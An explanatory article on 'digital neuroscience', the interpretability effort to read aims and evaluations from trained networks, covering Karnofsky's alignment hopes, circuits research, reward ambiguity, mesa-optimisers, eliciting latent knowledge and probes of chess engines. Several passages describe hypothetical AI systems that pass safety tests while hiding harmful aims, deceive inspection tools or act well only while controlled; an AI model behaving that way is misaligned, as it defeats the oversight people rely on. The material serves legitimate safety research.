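# Digital neuroscience: looking inside trained neural networks for what drives their decisions

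## What digital neuroscience is

Digital neuroscience is the attempt to find out what a trained neural network aims for, and how it weighs its options, by examining the numbers inside it. The usual alternative is to infer these from the network's behavior. The guiding comparison is with a traditional chess program, where a programmer can print out the score the program gives to any position.

A neural network has no such printout. It turns an input (a sentence, a picture, a chess position) into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, and nobody writes the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random. The network attempts a task, and a training program measures how well it did and adjusts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have given a better result. After enough rounds, the network does the task well. Training has then adjusted millions of numbers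 in a small network, or trillions in the largest, but it leaves no explanation of how they produce the behaviour. The *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a research site run by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, opens by saying of large language models, the networks that write text, that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

### The parts of a network

A toy example introduces most of the vocabulary. Suppose a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, is processing the words "the river bank". For each word, it keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Real lists have thousands of numbers, but the lists in this example have three. The list for "bank" starts as (1, 0, 0).

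The first component to act is an attention head, which carries information from earlier words to later ones. At "bank", this head draws mostly on "river" and adds (0, 0, 2) to the list, which becomes (1, 0, 2). Heads in real models often specialise. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) cites some that follow word position and others that follow grammatical relations.

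The next step is a neuron, which has one weight for each number in the list, say 2, −1 and 1. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results to get 2×1 − 1×0 + 1×2 = 4. The neuron keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero (many current models use a smoother rule). The result, 4, is the neuron's activation. The neuron then multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the product to the stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). If that fixed list is (0, 0.5, −0.25), the neuron adds (0, 2, −1), and the stream at "bank" becomes (1, 2, 1).

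The neuron's six fixed numbers are its weights. Training sets them and they do not change afterward, while the activations change with every input. Heads and neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer reads what the earlier ones left in the stream. The model computes its prediction of the next word from the final list of numbers.

A direction is a fixed weighting over many activations. With the weighting (0, 1, 0.5), the weighted sum of the stream at "bank" goes from 0 to 1 after the attention head and to 2.5 after the neuron. If the same sum were high in passages about rivers and low in passages about savings accounts, a researcher would say that the direction tracks a concept, something like "riverside". The activations don't come with such labels, so the researcher has to find the weighting and then show that the network uses it.

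### Karnofsky's proposal

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, presented the idea as "digital neuroscience" in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, a December 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. The post describes three hopes for avoiding a catastrophe in which very capable AI systems pursue aims that nobody intended: digital neuroscience, limiting what AI systems know or want, and having AI systems check one another. Karnofsky uses "aim" to mean a state of the world that a system calculates and plans how to reach, as a chess program does with checkmate.

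One reason to look inside a trained network is that tests of its behaviour may not reveal harmful aims. A system with harmless aims will pass a safety test, but so will one with harmful aims if it is capable enough to work out what the testers want to see. Karnofsky compares this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who looked unusually clean for years because he was so good at hiding his doping. Running more tests of the same kind helps little, since either kind of system would be expected to pass again. A system might also behave well only as long as people control it, and nobody can reliably test what it would do once they lost that control.

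Karnofsky borrows an analogy from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must use only interviews and work trials to choose an adult to run it. Some candidates want to help, some want to please, and some want to steal the company, but all of them can interview well. The choice would be much easier if the child could read minds.

Karnofsky sketches four possible outcomes for digital neuroscience. Under "failure", networks keep getting bigger and more tangled, and studying them stays about as hard as studying human brains. "Basic mind-reading" would let people detect that a system's internal beliefs contradict its statements, or that it is aiming for something its developers did not intend. This would give an early warning, though it might not show anyone how to repair the system. With "advanced mind-reading", people could follow a system's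 reasoning in detail, work out how a worrying aim arose, and keep making small corrections until they could verify that no worrying aims remained. "Mind-writing" would let people alter the network directly, without trial-and-error training.

Researchers need not achieve these in order, since crude mind-writing existed well before any dependable mind-reading. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), a note by the researcher Chris Olah, mentions one experiment that removed trees from a network's generated images by switching off neurons, and another that made a game-playing agent unable to see one particular enemy but left its other skills intact. Basic mind-reading also covers two rather different achievements. Finding where a network represents what is true may be enough to catch a lie, but catching an unintended aim requires first working out what an aim would look like among the activations,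 which is much less settled.

Karnofsky puts the odds of basic mind-reading at "around 50/50" if AI that transforms the world is less than a decade away, and expects the field to get at least that far if it has several decades. Karnofsky considers the more ambitious outcomes less likely but "definitely possible". These estimates are one person's judgement of a young field, not the result of a calculation.

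The post also warns that if developers shut down or retrain every system whose internals look bad, they might be selecting for systems whose internals merely look good. Karnofsky tentatively thinks a system would find it quite a bit harder to disguise its own workings than to behave deceptively. That seems right for deliberate disguise, but this selection can happen without any intent by the system, because developers who keep every system that passes inspection will also keep those with problems the inspection misses.

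### The circuits work behind it

The technical work behind digital neuroscience is older than the name. In 2019 Olah led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of image-recognition networks, and Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, wrote up the case for that work as he understood it from long conversations with Olah. The main benefit was that developers could inspect what a system had learned before releasing it, and if it had picked up some dangerous stand-in for the intended goal, they could throw it away and train another. Hubinger adds that this works as long as the system is not actively trying to deceive the inspection tools.

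The team measured progress with an "auditing game". One researcher altered a network, for instance by making it label any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A colleague then had to work out the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes.

Olah's most unusual belief, as Hubinger reports it, was that people could understand a network completely. Hubinger's account compares this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code, which might be as long as the Linux kernel and still be faithful. Olah also expected networks to become clearer as they improved, up to roughly human ability, after which their concepts might become alien. The supporting example was that InceptionV1, an image classifier, is easier to read than AlexNet, an earlier and weaker one, but a single pair of networks is weak evidence for a trend.

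Much better evidence for a narrower claim came the next year. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported on thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons, with examples from InceptionV1. They made three claims, all of which they called speculative: networks consist of understandable features, which correspond to directions; weights connect these features into circuits, which people can also understand; and similar features and circuits appear in different networks. Their evidence included a circuit that detects a dog's head from its eyes, snout, fur and tongue, and another that detects a car from its wheels and windows.

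Their most thorough case is a family of neurons that respond to curves, each at a different orientation. When they generated images from random noise to excite these neurons as strongly as possible, the images showed curves. They also checked which photographs activated the neurons, tested them with artificial curves, and rotated images until one neuron stopped responding and the neuron for the next orientation started. From the weights, they worked out how the network detects curves, and they confirmed that later neurons that take input from the curve detectors respond to shapes such as circles and spirals. Finally, they set the weights of a replacement by hand, and it behaved much like the original. This is the most demanding check, because a replacement based on a wrong account of the mechanism would probably not have worked.

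Other neurons were harder to interpret, such as one that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic and saw them as a major obstacle, because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each is effectively 25 connections to disentangle. Partly for this reason, much of the later work focused on features spread across many neurons instead of on single neurons.

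That verdict is now in dispute. Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In* now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that the field, himself included, had misread its own early examples. Almost no neuron in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 made sense, but 99 to 100 percent did after ordinary improvements to the design, with the size and training data unchanged. Cammarata's preliminary estimate is that about 90 percent of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases.

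*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous reply, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. This suggests that explaining any one prediction takes more work as models grow, but it does not contradict Cammarata's claims about what single neurons do.

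Readable neurons would make the work easier, but they would not show what outcome a network pursues. The InceptionV1 circuits all help identify what is in a picture, and a picture classifier has no options to weigh. Showing that a system pursues a particular outcome is a further step beyond showing that one of its parts detects curves, and *Zoom In* did not attempt it.

### How far the comparison with brains holds

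Olah's 2021 note mostly lists reasons why studying an artificial neural network is easier than studying a brain. Researchers can record every neuron in a network, without noise, on as many inputs as they like. The same input produces the same activations every time. Researchers can also read the strength of every connection, and switch off or rewrite any neuron. Those at different institutions can study the identical network, so Olah's colleagues all know one particular neuron in InceptionV1 as a car detector.

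Neuroscientists have nothing close to this for brains. According to Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, researchers could at that time record nearly a whole nervous system, neuron by neuron, only in the zebrafish and a tiny worm, *C. elegans*. In mice, the most they had recorded at once was about a million neurons. However, He and colleagues point out that some companies let outsiders use an AI model only through an interface that hides its internals. For those models, only the developer has these advantages.

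Access to a network's internals is not enough to explain its behaviour, however. Biologists have mapped every neuron and connection in the worm *C. elegans*, but He and colleagues point out that the map alone did not explain how the worm's nervous system produces its behaviour. Neuroscientists who tried their methods on a microprocessor, a device that engineers understand completely, had similar trouble. He and colleagues give some reasons to expect the same difficulty with artificial networks. Information that an experimenter can decode from a group of neurons may play no part in what the animal does. When researchers disable one component of a network, others sometimes compensate, which hides its function. Different mechanisms can also perform the same function, so an explanation that holds for one model or set of inputs may fail for another.

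Nobody has yet explained the full wiring of a large language model, and two leading teams no longer make that their first priority. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could try to solve directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar move at Anthropic, toward safety work expected to pay off within about 18 months. Part of the reason is a new form of Karnofsky's problem. Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which overseers can read, but newer ones can do more of their thinking without writing it down.

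What researchers have to go on is therefore evidence of several kinds, most of them with a counterpart in the study of brains:

- Theory works out what would have to be true inside a network for it to contain an evaluation or a goal at all.
- In recording, researchers run many inputs through a network and try to predict some property, such as which side is winning a game, from the activations alone.
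- Intervention means changing an activation or removing a part to see whether the behaviour changes, much as neuroscientists silence neurons in an animal.
- Studies of wiring trace which parts feed which others on the way from input to output.
- For a blind test, one team trains a hidden aim into a model, and a second team that does not know the aim tries to find it.
- A case report begins with something a model has already done, often in real use, and looks inside for what drove it.

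## Theory: what would count as finding an evaluation or a goal

### An engine with a readable score

The chess program in the guiding comparison goes back to Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), which proposed that a program score positions with a formula simple enough to work out on paper. The formula compares White's points with Black's. A queen counts 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3, and a pawn 1. A doubled, isolated or backward pawn loses half a point, and each legal move adds 0.1. The king counts 200, so that nothing else on the board can make up for losing it.

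Suppose White is a knight up and two pawns down, has one more doubled pawn than Black, and has five more legal moves to choose from. The score is

3 − 2 − 0.5 + (5 × 0.1) = +1.0

so White is ahead by about the value of a pawn. Anyone who disagrees can point to the number they would change. Shannon described the 0.5 and the 0.1 as rough estimates, and observed that changing the coefficients changes the program's style of play.

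To choose a move, the program has to look ahead as well as score positions. In Shannon's smallest example, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine positions to score. Black will presumably choose the reply that leaves the lowest score, so each White move is worth only the lowest of its three scores. Those values are +1, −7 and −6, so the program plays the first move. A deeper search alternates between taking the highest and lowest scores, but the number of positions grows fast. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, looking three moves ahead for each side means scoring about a billion positions.

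The formula works only in quiet positions. If White's queen has just captured Black's, the formula gives White 9 points for an extra queen, even if Black is about to recapture. Shannon proposed following captures and checks until the position settled, and only then scoring it.

### Four things a reader might be looking for

A person wrote Shannon's program, so its parts are separated. Someone examining a trained network could be looking for any of four easily confused things: the objective the network was trained on, a goal, an evaluation, or a search.

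The training objective is the measure the training program used to adjust the weights, such as the share of games won. Once training stops, it has no further effect on what the network does. A capable network might still represent the objective as a fact about its situation, much as a student can know the marking scheme, but that would not mean the network pursues it.

A goal is an outcome that the network represents and selects its actions to bring about. It can differ from the training objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) gives the example of an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may learn to head for doors or for red things, and it would behave the same way in the training mazes in either case. The difference would appear only in a maze with a blue door and a red object that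 isn't a door. Inside the network, a goal might take the form of activations that mark the target's location. Overwriting them with another location should then send the agent there.

An evaluation would be a number in the network's activations, or a direction that yields one, that rises as the prospects improve. DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero has one by design, because its value head estimates the game's result. Most networks have no such output, so researchers have to search the activations for one. Finding an evaluation would not show that a network has a goal, because a network that only predicts who will win other people's games needs an evaluation even though it chooses no moves.

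A network that uses search would represent several possible futures, score each one, and choose an action based on the best. In *Adrià Garriga-Alonso on Detecting AI Scheming*, an AXRP podcast interview, the FAR.AI researcher says he had hoped to find that last step even in networks that nobody could otherwise interpret. Researchers would only need to find where the network compares many numbers and picks the best, without knowing how it represents a future or why it scores one above another.

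Daniel Filan, the interviewer, objected that such a step would not show that the goal is long-term, since someone who simply likes waving their left arm could score actions the same way. Garriga-Alonso replied that networks probably handle short-term goals with stored skills, without comparing outcomes, but he had also come to doubt the original hope. An AI that hides its intentions may need only a short chain of reasoning (if I don't look well-behaved, I won't get what I want), without surveying possible futures.

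A system can also perform very well with no goal, evaluation or search inside it. Shannon mentions a chess player that is just a dictionary listing the correct move for every possible position. Nobody could build it, because there are roughly 10^43 positions, but it would play perfectly. The dictionary would contain only positions and moves, even if someone had used search and evaluation to compile it.

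Hubinger and colleagues make the same point with a bottle cap. It keeps water in because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself does no searching. A trained network could be a more practical version of the dictionary, with many thousands of rules of thumb, such as "attack a pinned piece", instead of individual entries. Each rule would help the network win games without representing winning.

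### Why behaviour is not enough

It would be much less work to infer a system's goal from what it does. Unfortunately, many different goals produce the same behaviour.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which changes to an agent's rewards leave its best course of action unchanged. Doubling every reward is an obvious example. A less obvious one starts by assigning an arbitrary number Φ to every state. Each step from a state s to a state s′ then earns an extra

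F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts rewards that come one step later. Take γ = 1, and suppose an agent earns 10 for reaching a door and loses 1 for every step. The direct route takes one step and totals 9. A detour through a side room takes two steps and totals 8. Now set Φ to 4 in the side room and to 0 everywhere else. Entering the side room earns an extra 4 and leaving it costs 4, so the detour still totals 8 and the direct route is still best. The two reward schemes disagree about whether entering the side room is worth anything, but an agent that plans well behaves identically under both. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of addition can change the best behaviour in some environment.

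Watching the agent learn may not help either. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives these extra rewards with one that doesn't but starts with different estimates of how good each action is. The two make the same updates throughout learning, and for a broad class of learners an observer could not tell them apart.

This ambiguity is fairly harmless, because all the rewards in question recommend the same actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a worse one, which appears as soon as the observer stops assuming that the agent is rational. They divide an agent into a reward function R, which covers what it wants, and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all its skill and all its biases. The observer sees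 only the result, p(R). Now define −p as the planner that does with any reward what p would do with the opposite reward. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

so a rational agent with reward R behaves exactly like an anti-rational agent with reward −R. Someone who orders tea instead of coffee may like tea and choose sensibly, or may detest tea and reliably choose what they detest. Further orders won't settle it, because both accounts predict every one of them.

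Armstrong and Mindermann show that the second account is only slightly more complex than the first, at least if complexity means the length of the shortest program that produces the account, because it adds little more than two minus signs. Other accounts are probably shorter than the sensible one, which for a human being would have to specify a long list of biases and their sizes. In one of them, the agent has no preferences at all and its planner just outputs the observed behaviour. In another, the agent gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever it does, and its planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to bring assumptions about what people plausibly want, or what counts as roughly rational, because observation alone cannot provide them.

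Their subject was human preferences, but the algebra doesn't depend on that. Their result is probably the best single argument for looking inside a network, because the rival accounts of its behavior describe different machinery. A table of moves, a list of approved actions and a program that scores outcomes could all behave alike, but anyone who could read them could tell them apart. Reading them would still leave one ambiguity, because an engine that stores how *bad* each position is and picks the lowest number is Shannon's engine with the signs reversed. A researcher who finds a score therefore can't infer what the network pursues without also knowing how the rest of the network uses that score.

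### What a general agent must contain

None of this guarantees that there is anything inside to find. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) provide a partial guarantee in *General agents contain world models*, where they prove that any sufficiently general agent encodes a model of its world. People use "world model" for many things, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out. Richens and colleagues mean a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

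Their proof relies on giving the agent either-or goals. For example, suppose a lever lights a lamp with some probability that the researcher does not know. The agent must press one of two buttons and then pull the lever 100 times. If it presses the blue button, its goal is for the lamp to light more than k times. If it presses the red button, its goal is for the lamp to light k times or fewer. An agent that is good at achieving goals will press the button for the more likely outcome, which is blue when k is small. The researcher keeps raising k until the agent switches to red. If the switch comes at around k = 30, the researcher can infer that the lamp lights about 30 percent of the time, even though the agent never stated a probability.

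Agents need not be perfect for this to work. Take an agent that can handle goals made of up to n sub-goals in sequence, and whose chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The error in the estimate of any probability P is then at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, an agent that is half as successful as the best possible agent (δ = 0.5) on goals of up to 101 sub-goals gives an error of at most 0.1. If it is equally successful on goals of up to 10,001 sub-goals, the limit falls to 0.01. Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method on an artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's condition, but the average error was still low.

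The assumptions are fairly strong. The world has a finite number of states, the agent can see which one it is in, every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities never change. The agent also never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) has since extended the result to agents that randomise, to partly hidden worlds, and to agents that can achieve a smaller range of goals. The estimates are less accurate when the agent randomises.

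Multi-step goals are essential, because Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at goals it must achieve with its next action while its choices give no information about the probabilities. For digital neuroscience, the bigger limitation is that they extract the model from the agent's choices without examining its internals. The theorem does not locate the model among the activations, and, as they point out, it does not show that the agent uses the model to plan. It also does not help identify an agent's goal, because the researcher must supply every goal in the procedure.

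### Three proposals and their difficulties

Hubinger and colleagues proposed looking for a network that is itself an optimiser, a more specific target than a world model. They define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser, from the Greek for "below", because another optimiser, the training program, produced it.

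They expect search to be more useful when situations vary a lot, and they illustrate why with a simple model. Suppose training has 1,000 units of effort (the numbers here are made up, but the trade-off is theirs). All of it could go to ready-made rules, divided among N kinds of situation, or 500 units could go to building a general search that is worth 10 units in every situation, and the rest to rules. With 10 kinds of situation, rules alone provide 100 units for each, and the mixture provides 500/10 + 10 = 60. With 1,000 kinds, rules alone provide 1 unit for each, and the mixture provides 10.5. They acknowledge that the model rests on questionable assumptions.

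The definition is open to doubt. Hubinger and colleagues concede in a footnote to the same paper that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective, so a researcher who looks only for search could miss a network that reliably steers towards some outcome by other means. Rules of thumb also run faster than search, so they expect training that penalises computing time to favour rules of thumb. They expect memory to favour search, because a network that can store intermediate results has longer to search. Language models that write out their reasoning now have this kind of memory, so some of their search may happen in text as well as in their activations.

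*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) asks how to find out what a network knows, rather than what its goals are. Cold Takes describes much of the research that followed as digital neuroscience. The paper's example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the AI carries out whichever sequence leads to footage that people would like. Some sequences produce such footage by tampering with the camera. To forecast that footage correctly, the predictor must somehow take the tampering into account. The developers therefore add a second output, the reporter, and train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They have to train it on simple cases, where people are sure of the answer.

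The reporter could get those cases right either by translating what the predictor has worked out about the diamond or by working out what a person watching the footage would believe. Christiano and colleagues call these two kinds of reporter the direct translator and the human simulator. Only the translator would report tampering that people can't see, but the two give identical answers on the training cases, so training doesn't clearly favor the translator. If people mislabel some cases, the simulator scores better.

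A probe trained on human judgements may not find the network's own evaluation. For example, a probe that predicts how experts would rate a chess position may instead have found the features that experts use to rate it.

The Alignment Research Center, which had published their analysis, then offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes the main families of proposals and their counterexamples. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, because the human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same. But a reporter could use that state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the footage. Another idea was to penalise a reporter for changing its answer when the predictor's state has barely changed. That fails if the predictor stores facts as something like sentences,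 where inserting "not" is a tiny change that greatly alters the meaning.

These counterexamples describe imaginary networks, and the original analysis assumes that both the predictor and the human reason with a simple cause-and-effect diagram. Christiano and colleagues accept that real networks will be messier, but argue that a method should also work in the simple case and that messiness is unlikely to make honest reporting easier. That rule is sensible for anyone who wants a guarantee, but it does not show that a given probe on a real network has learned to imitate people. Researchers can only find that out by testing the probe.

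In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), John Wentworth considers what people could do if their tools for reading networks were already excellent. His answer is to "just retarget the search". If a network contains a general search procedure that can take different goals, and also contains concepts that correspond to human ones, engineers could find the concept they want the system to aim for, find the search, and connect the two. The goal the network had learned in training would then no longer matter. Wentworth acknowledges that people would still have to choose the right target, and he does not consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

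In the comments, several readers doubted that a goal can be separated so cleanly from a search. One gave the example of Stockfish, a leading chess engine. If somebody reset it to collect pawns instead of winning, its shortcuts for spotting winning moves and its tables of solved endgames would no longer help. Shannon's improved program would have the same difficulty, since it saves time by concentrating on checks and captures, which are good moves to concentrate on only if the player is trying to win. Another reader argued that if a system can consider only ten plans, most of the work is in coming up with those ten.

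Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. For example, straight-line distance is a useful guide in a maze whatever the destination. People also regularly work out how to do new jobs. The objection seems right for narrow systems like chess engines, which only ever have one goal. Wentworth's reply is stronger for systems that take on new tasks on request, though even these may be much better at pursuing some goals than others.

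### A standard for the evidence

Suppose a researcher had Shannon's program only as unlabelled numbers and believed that one of them was the evaluation. The researcher would have to show four things, and would have to show the same four to identify a goal or a search in a trained network.

The structure has to be present, which in this case means that the number should match the formula across many positions. This is hard to establish with a probe because, as Richens and colleagues note, the knowledge may lie in the probe instead of the network, or in the two jointly.

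The program also has to use the number to choose its moves. A researcher can't establish this from recordings alone and has to intervene. If overwriting the number never changes a move, the number is probably a by-product.

Even a number that the program uses may not explain its choices. A chess program could use its score only to decide when to resign. Overwriting the score would then change the program's behaviour, but the score would not explain why the program moved a knight. A good account predicts *which* option the program will switch to when the score is overwritten. In Shannon's example, raising the value of the second move from −7 to +2 should make the program play that move instead of the first.

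Finally, the account has to hold on inputs that weren't used to produce it. In chess, a count of the pieces and a forecast of the result will often agree in quiet positions but differ in the middle of a queen exchange. Researchers have also proved that several different circuits can fit the same network, so a close fit to the cases that suggested an account is only weak evidence that it is the right one.

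## Reading concepts and evaluations from chess networks

Chess is a good place to try recording from neural networks because researchers can compute many facts about a position and then look for them in a network's activations. For example, a short program can work out who is ahead in material or whether a king is in check.

### From handwritten scores to learned ones

Until 2020, Stockfish scored positions with a formula like Shannon's but much more elaborate. It added up separate terms for material, mobility, king safety, threats and so on. If material gave White +1.0, mobility +0.2 and king safety −0.5, the total was +0.7. Anyone could print the terms and see that poor king safety was lowering White's score.

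In August 2020 the Stockfish team added a neural network to evaluate positions, as its handwritten formula already did. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* says the network takes basic inputs and learned from millions of positions scored by searching moderately far ahead. In one test of 60,000 games against the handwritten version, it won 24,193 and lost 8,543. Stockfish 16.1, released in 2024, removed the handwritten formula entirely.

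Stockfish's score is still easy to read, but the list of terms behind it is gone. The score used to be in pawns. According to the Stockfish FAQ, +1.0 now means a 50 percent chance of beating an equally strong opponent. In 2026, Stockfish 18 began giving the network extra inputs about threats, and Stockfish 19 added some about pairs of pawns, but the network still combines its inputs using weights learned in training rather than set by hand.

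AlphaZero never had a handwritten formula, because DeepMind trained it entirely on games against itself. Its network has two outputs for any position. The policy head gives a probability for each possible move, and the value head gives a number between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). During training, the value head learned to predict how games ended, and the policy head learned to predict which moves AlphaZero's search would favour. The search uses both outputs to decide which continuations to explore further. The value therefore influences AlphaZero's moves by design while the search is on, but it has no effect if someone turns the search off and plays the move the policy head gives the highest probability.

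Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine built on the same approach. Its newer transformer networks play at grandmaster level, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). The evaluation is easy to find in all these engines, but working out what goes into it is hard.

### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether layer 10 of a chess network carries the material balance. The researcher runs many positions through the network and records the list of activations, h, at that layer. A separate program computes the correct balance, y, for each position. The researcher then looks for a list of weights w and a constant b that make

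w·h + b

as close as possible to y across all these positions. Here w·h means the weighted sum of the activations. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. The probe's weights define a direction, and the question is how well that direction tracks the material balance.

The researcher answers it with positions that played no part in choosing the weights. A common measure is

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

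If three test positions have true balances of −1, 0 and +1, and the probe predicts −0.5, 0 and +0.5, the squared errors add up to 0.5. The squared differences between the true balances and their average add up to 2, so r² is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

A high score may not reflect anything the network has learned, so the researcher needs baselines. One is to fit the same kind of probe to the raw board, where some facts, such as the number of queens, are already easy to read. Another is to probe an untrained copy of the network, because even random weights spread the board over thousands of numbers, which can make some facts easier to extract. The third is to replace the correct answers with random numbers. A probe with thousands of weights might memorise its training positions, but if the method is sound, it will score about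 zero on new ones.

A network can't add information about a position, because everything it computes comes from the board. Its layers can only make some facts easier to extract. A probe that beats its baselines shows that training has put a fact in a form that a very simple model can extract.

Finding a fact in a layer with a probe does not show that the network uses it. If a layer has two activations, *a* and *c*, and the rest of the network computes 3*c*, a probe could read *a* perfectly, yet changing *a* would never change the output. The probe may also have found something that merely accompanies the concept. If the two nearly always occur together, testing the probe on more positions of the same kind will not reveal the mistake.

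### Human concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) applied this method on a large scale in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*. They took positions from 100,000 human games, fitted most probes on 100,000 positions and tested them on 30,000 others. The network has 20 layers, each with 16,384 activations. They saved copies of it during a million training steps and fitted a new probe for every concept at every layer of each copy. The concepts included the parts of Stockfish 8's handwritten evaluation and 116 that they programmed themselves, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They penalised large weights so that each probe relied on relatively few activations and had less capacity to compute the concept itself.

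Stockfish's total score was almost unreadable early in training and started to become readable after 16,000 steps. By 64,000 steps, a probe on layer 10 could predict the score with an r² above 0.75, according to a longer 2021 preprint of the same work. Many other concepts became readable at around 32,000 steps. Probe accuracy typically rose over the first ten layers and then levelled off. For most of these concepts, accuracy was low with the raw board or the untrained network, and it was zero everywhere with random labels. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so it can't have learned these concepts by imitating people.

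The results were much less tidy for some concepts. Pawn features, such as the number of pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop, were often hard to predict. The penalty on weights may partly explain this, since a fact that depends on many squares needs many weights. Stockfish's scores for threats and for material imbalance (a bonus for certain combinations of pieces) were easiest to read in early layers and much harder in later ones. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network either discards this information after using it or later stores it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

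McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the layer-10 probe's output differed most from Stockfish's score. In 12 of them the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore a half-finished exchange because its search follows captures until the position settles, as Shannon had proposed. AlphaZero's search stops at a fixed depth, so its network has to account for captures that are about to happen. The probe was trained to reproduce Stockfish's score, but here it seems to have picked up something closer to AlphaZero's own assessment. This was the first combination of concept, layer and training step that McGrath and colleagues tried, so they had not picked it for being striking.

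A probe could predict whether the opponent threatened mate in one, and its accuracy rose throughout the network, which was another sign of look-ahead. Later work probed Leela for its own future moves.

McGrath and colleagues also approached the value head from the outside. They predicted its output from differences in piece counts alone:

v ≈ tanh(w₁·pawns + w₂·knights + w₃·bishops + w₄·rooks + w₅·queens + b)

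Here tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. Suppose a pawn has a weight of 0.1, a knight has a weight of 0.3 and b is zero. A player who is a knight up and two pawns down then gets tanh(0.3 − 0.2), or about 0.1. Dividing every weight by the pawn's weight puts the pieces on the familiar scale, where a pawn is worth 1 and a knight 3. In AlphaZero, the weights settled close to the conventional piece values after about 128,000 training steps.

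That result is striking because nobody had taught the network what a queen is worth. But it is evidence only about the network's output, since the fit uses the boards and the network's values for them, not the activations in between. A network could produce values that follow the piece count without adding up the pieces.

When they used Stockfish's broader concepts instead, material and space had a detectable weight after 2,000 steps. The weights of king safety, threats and mobility became detectable only after more than 8,000 steps and grew substantially only from about 32,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, had studied games between saved copies of the network without seeing these results, and his conclusions agree well with them. He judged that the 16,000-step copy had only a crude grasp of material and the 32,000-step copy a solid one, and that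 later copies were better mainly at judging attacks on the king.

A successful probe may reveal little about the final evaluation. For example, probes could read imbalance from the early layers but not from the last one, and imbalance had almost no weight in predicting the value. A full list of readable concepts would not reveal which move the network prefers, either. A second training run developed the concepts in much the same way as the first. But when McGrath and colleagues compared four runs on one standard opening, two gave a particular reply a probability of about 90 percent, and the other two gave it less than 8 percent.

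### A network and the formula it replaced

Stockfish 14.1 contained both evaluations, so researchers could compare them on the same positions. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, did this with 100,000 positions. The two agreed roughly on the value of the pieces, but a weighted sum of the handwritten concepts explained less than half of the variation in the network's scores. (Their separate breakdown of each concept's contribution adds up to about 0.75 for the network, which is hard to square with that figure, but on either number a good deal is left over.)

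King safety showed one of the largest gaps in that breakdown. The handwritten term contributed 0.086 to the old evaluation but only 0.019 to the network's. In probing tests, king safety also matched the first hidden layer's activations poorly. These results do not necessarily mean that the network learned little about protecting a king.

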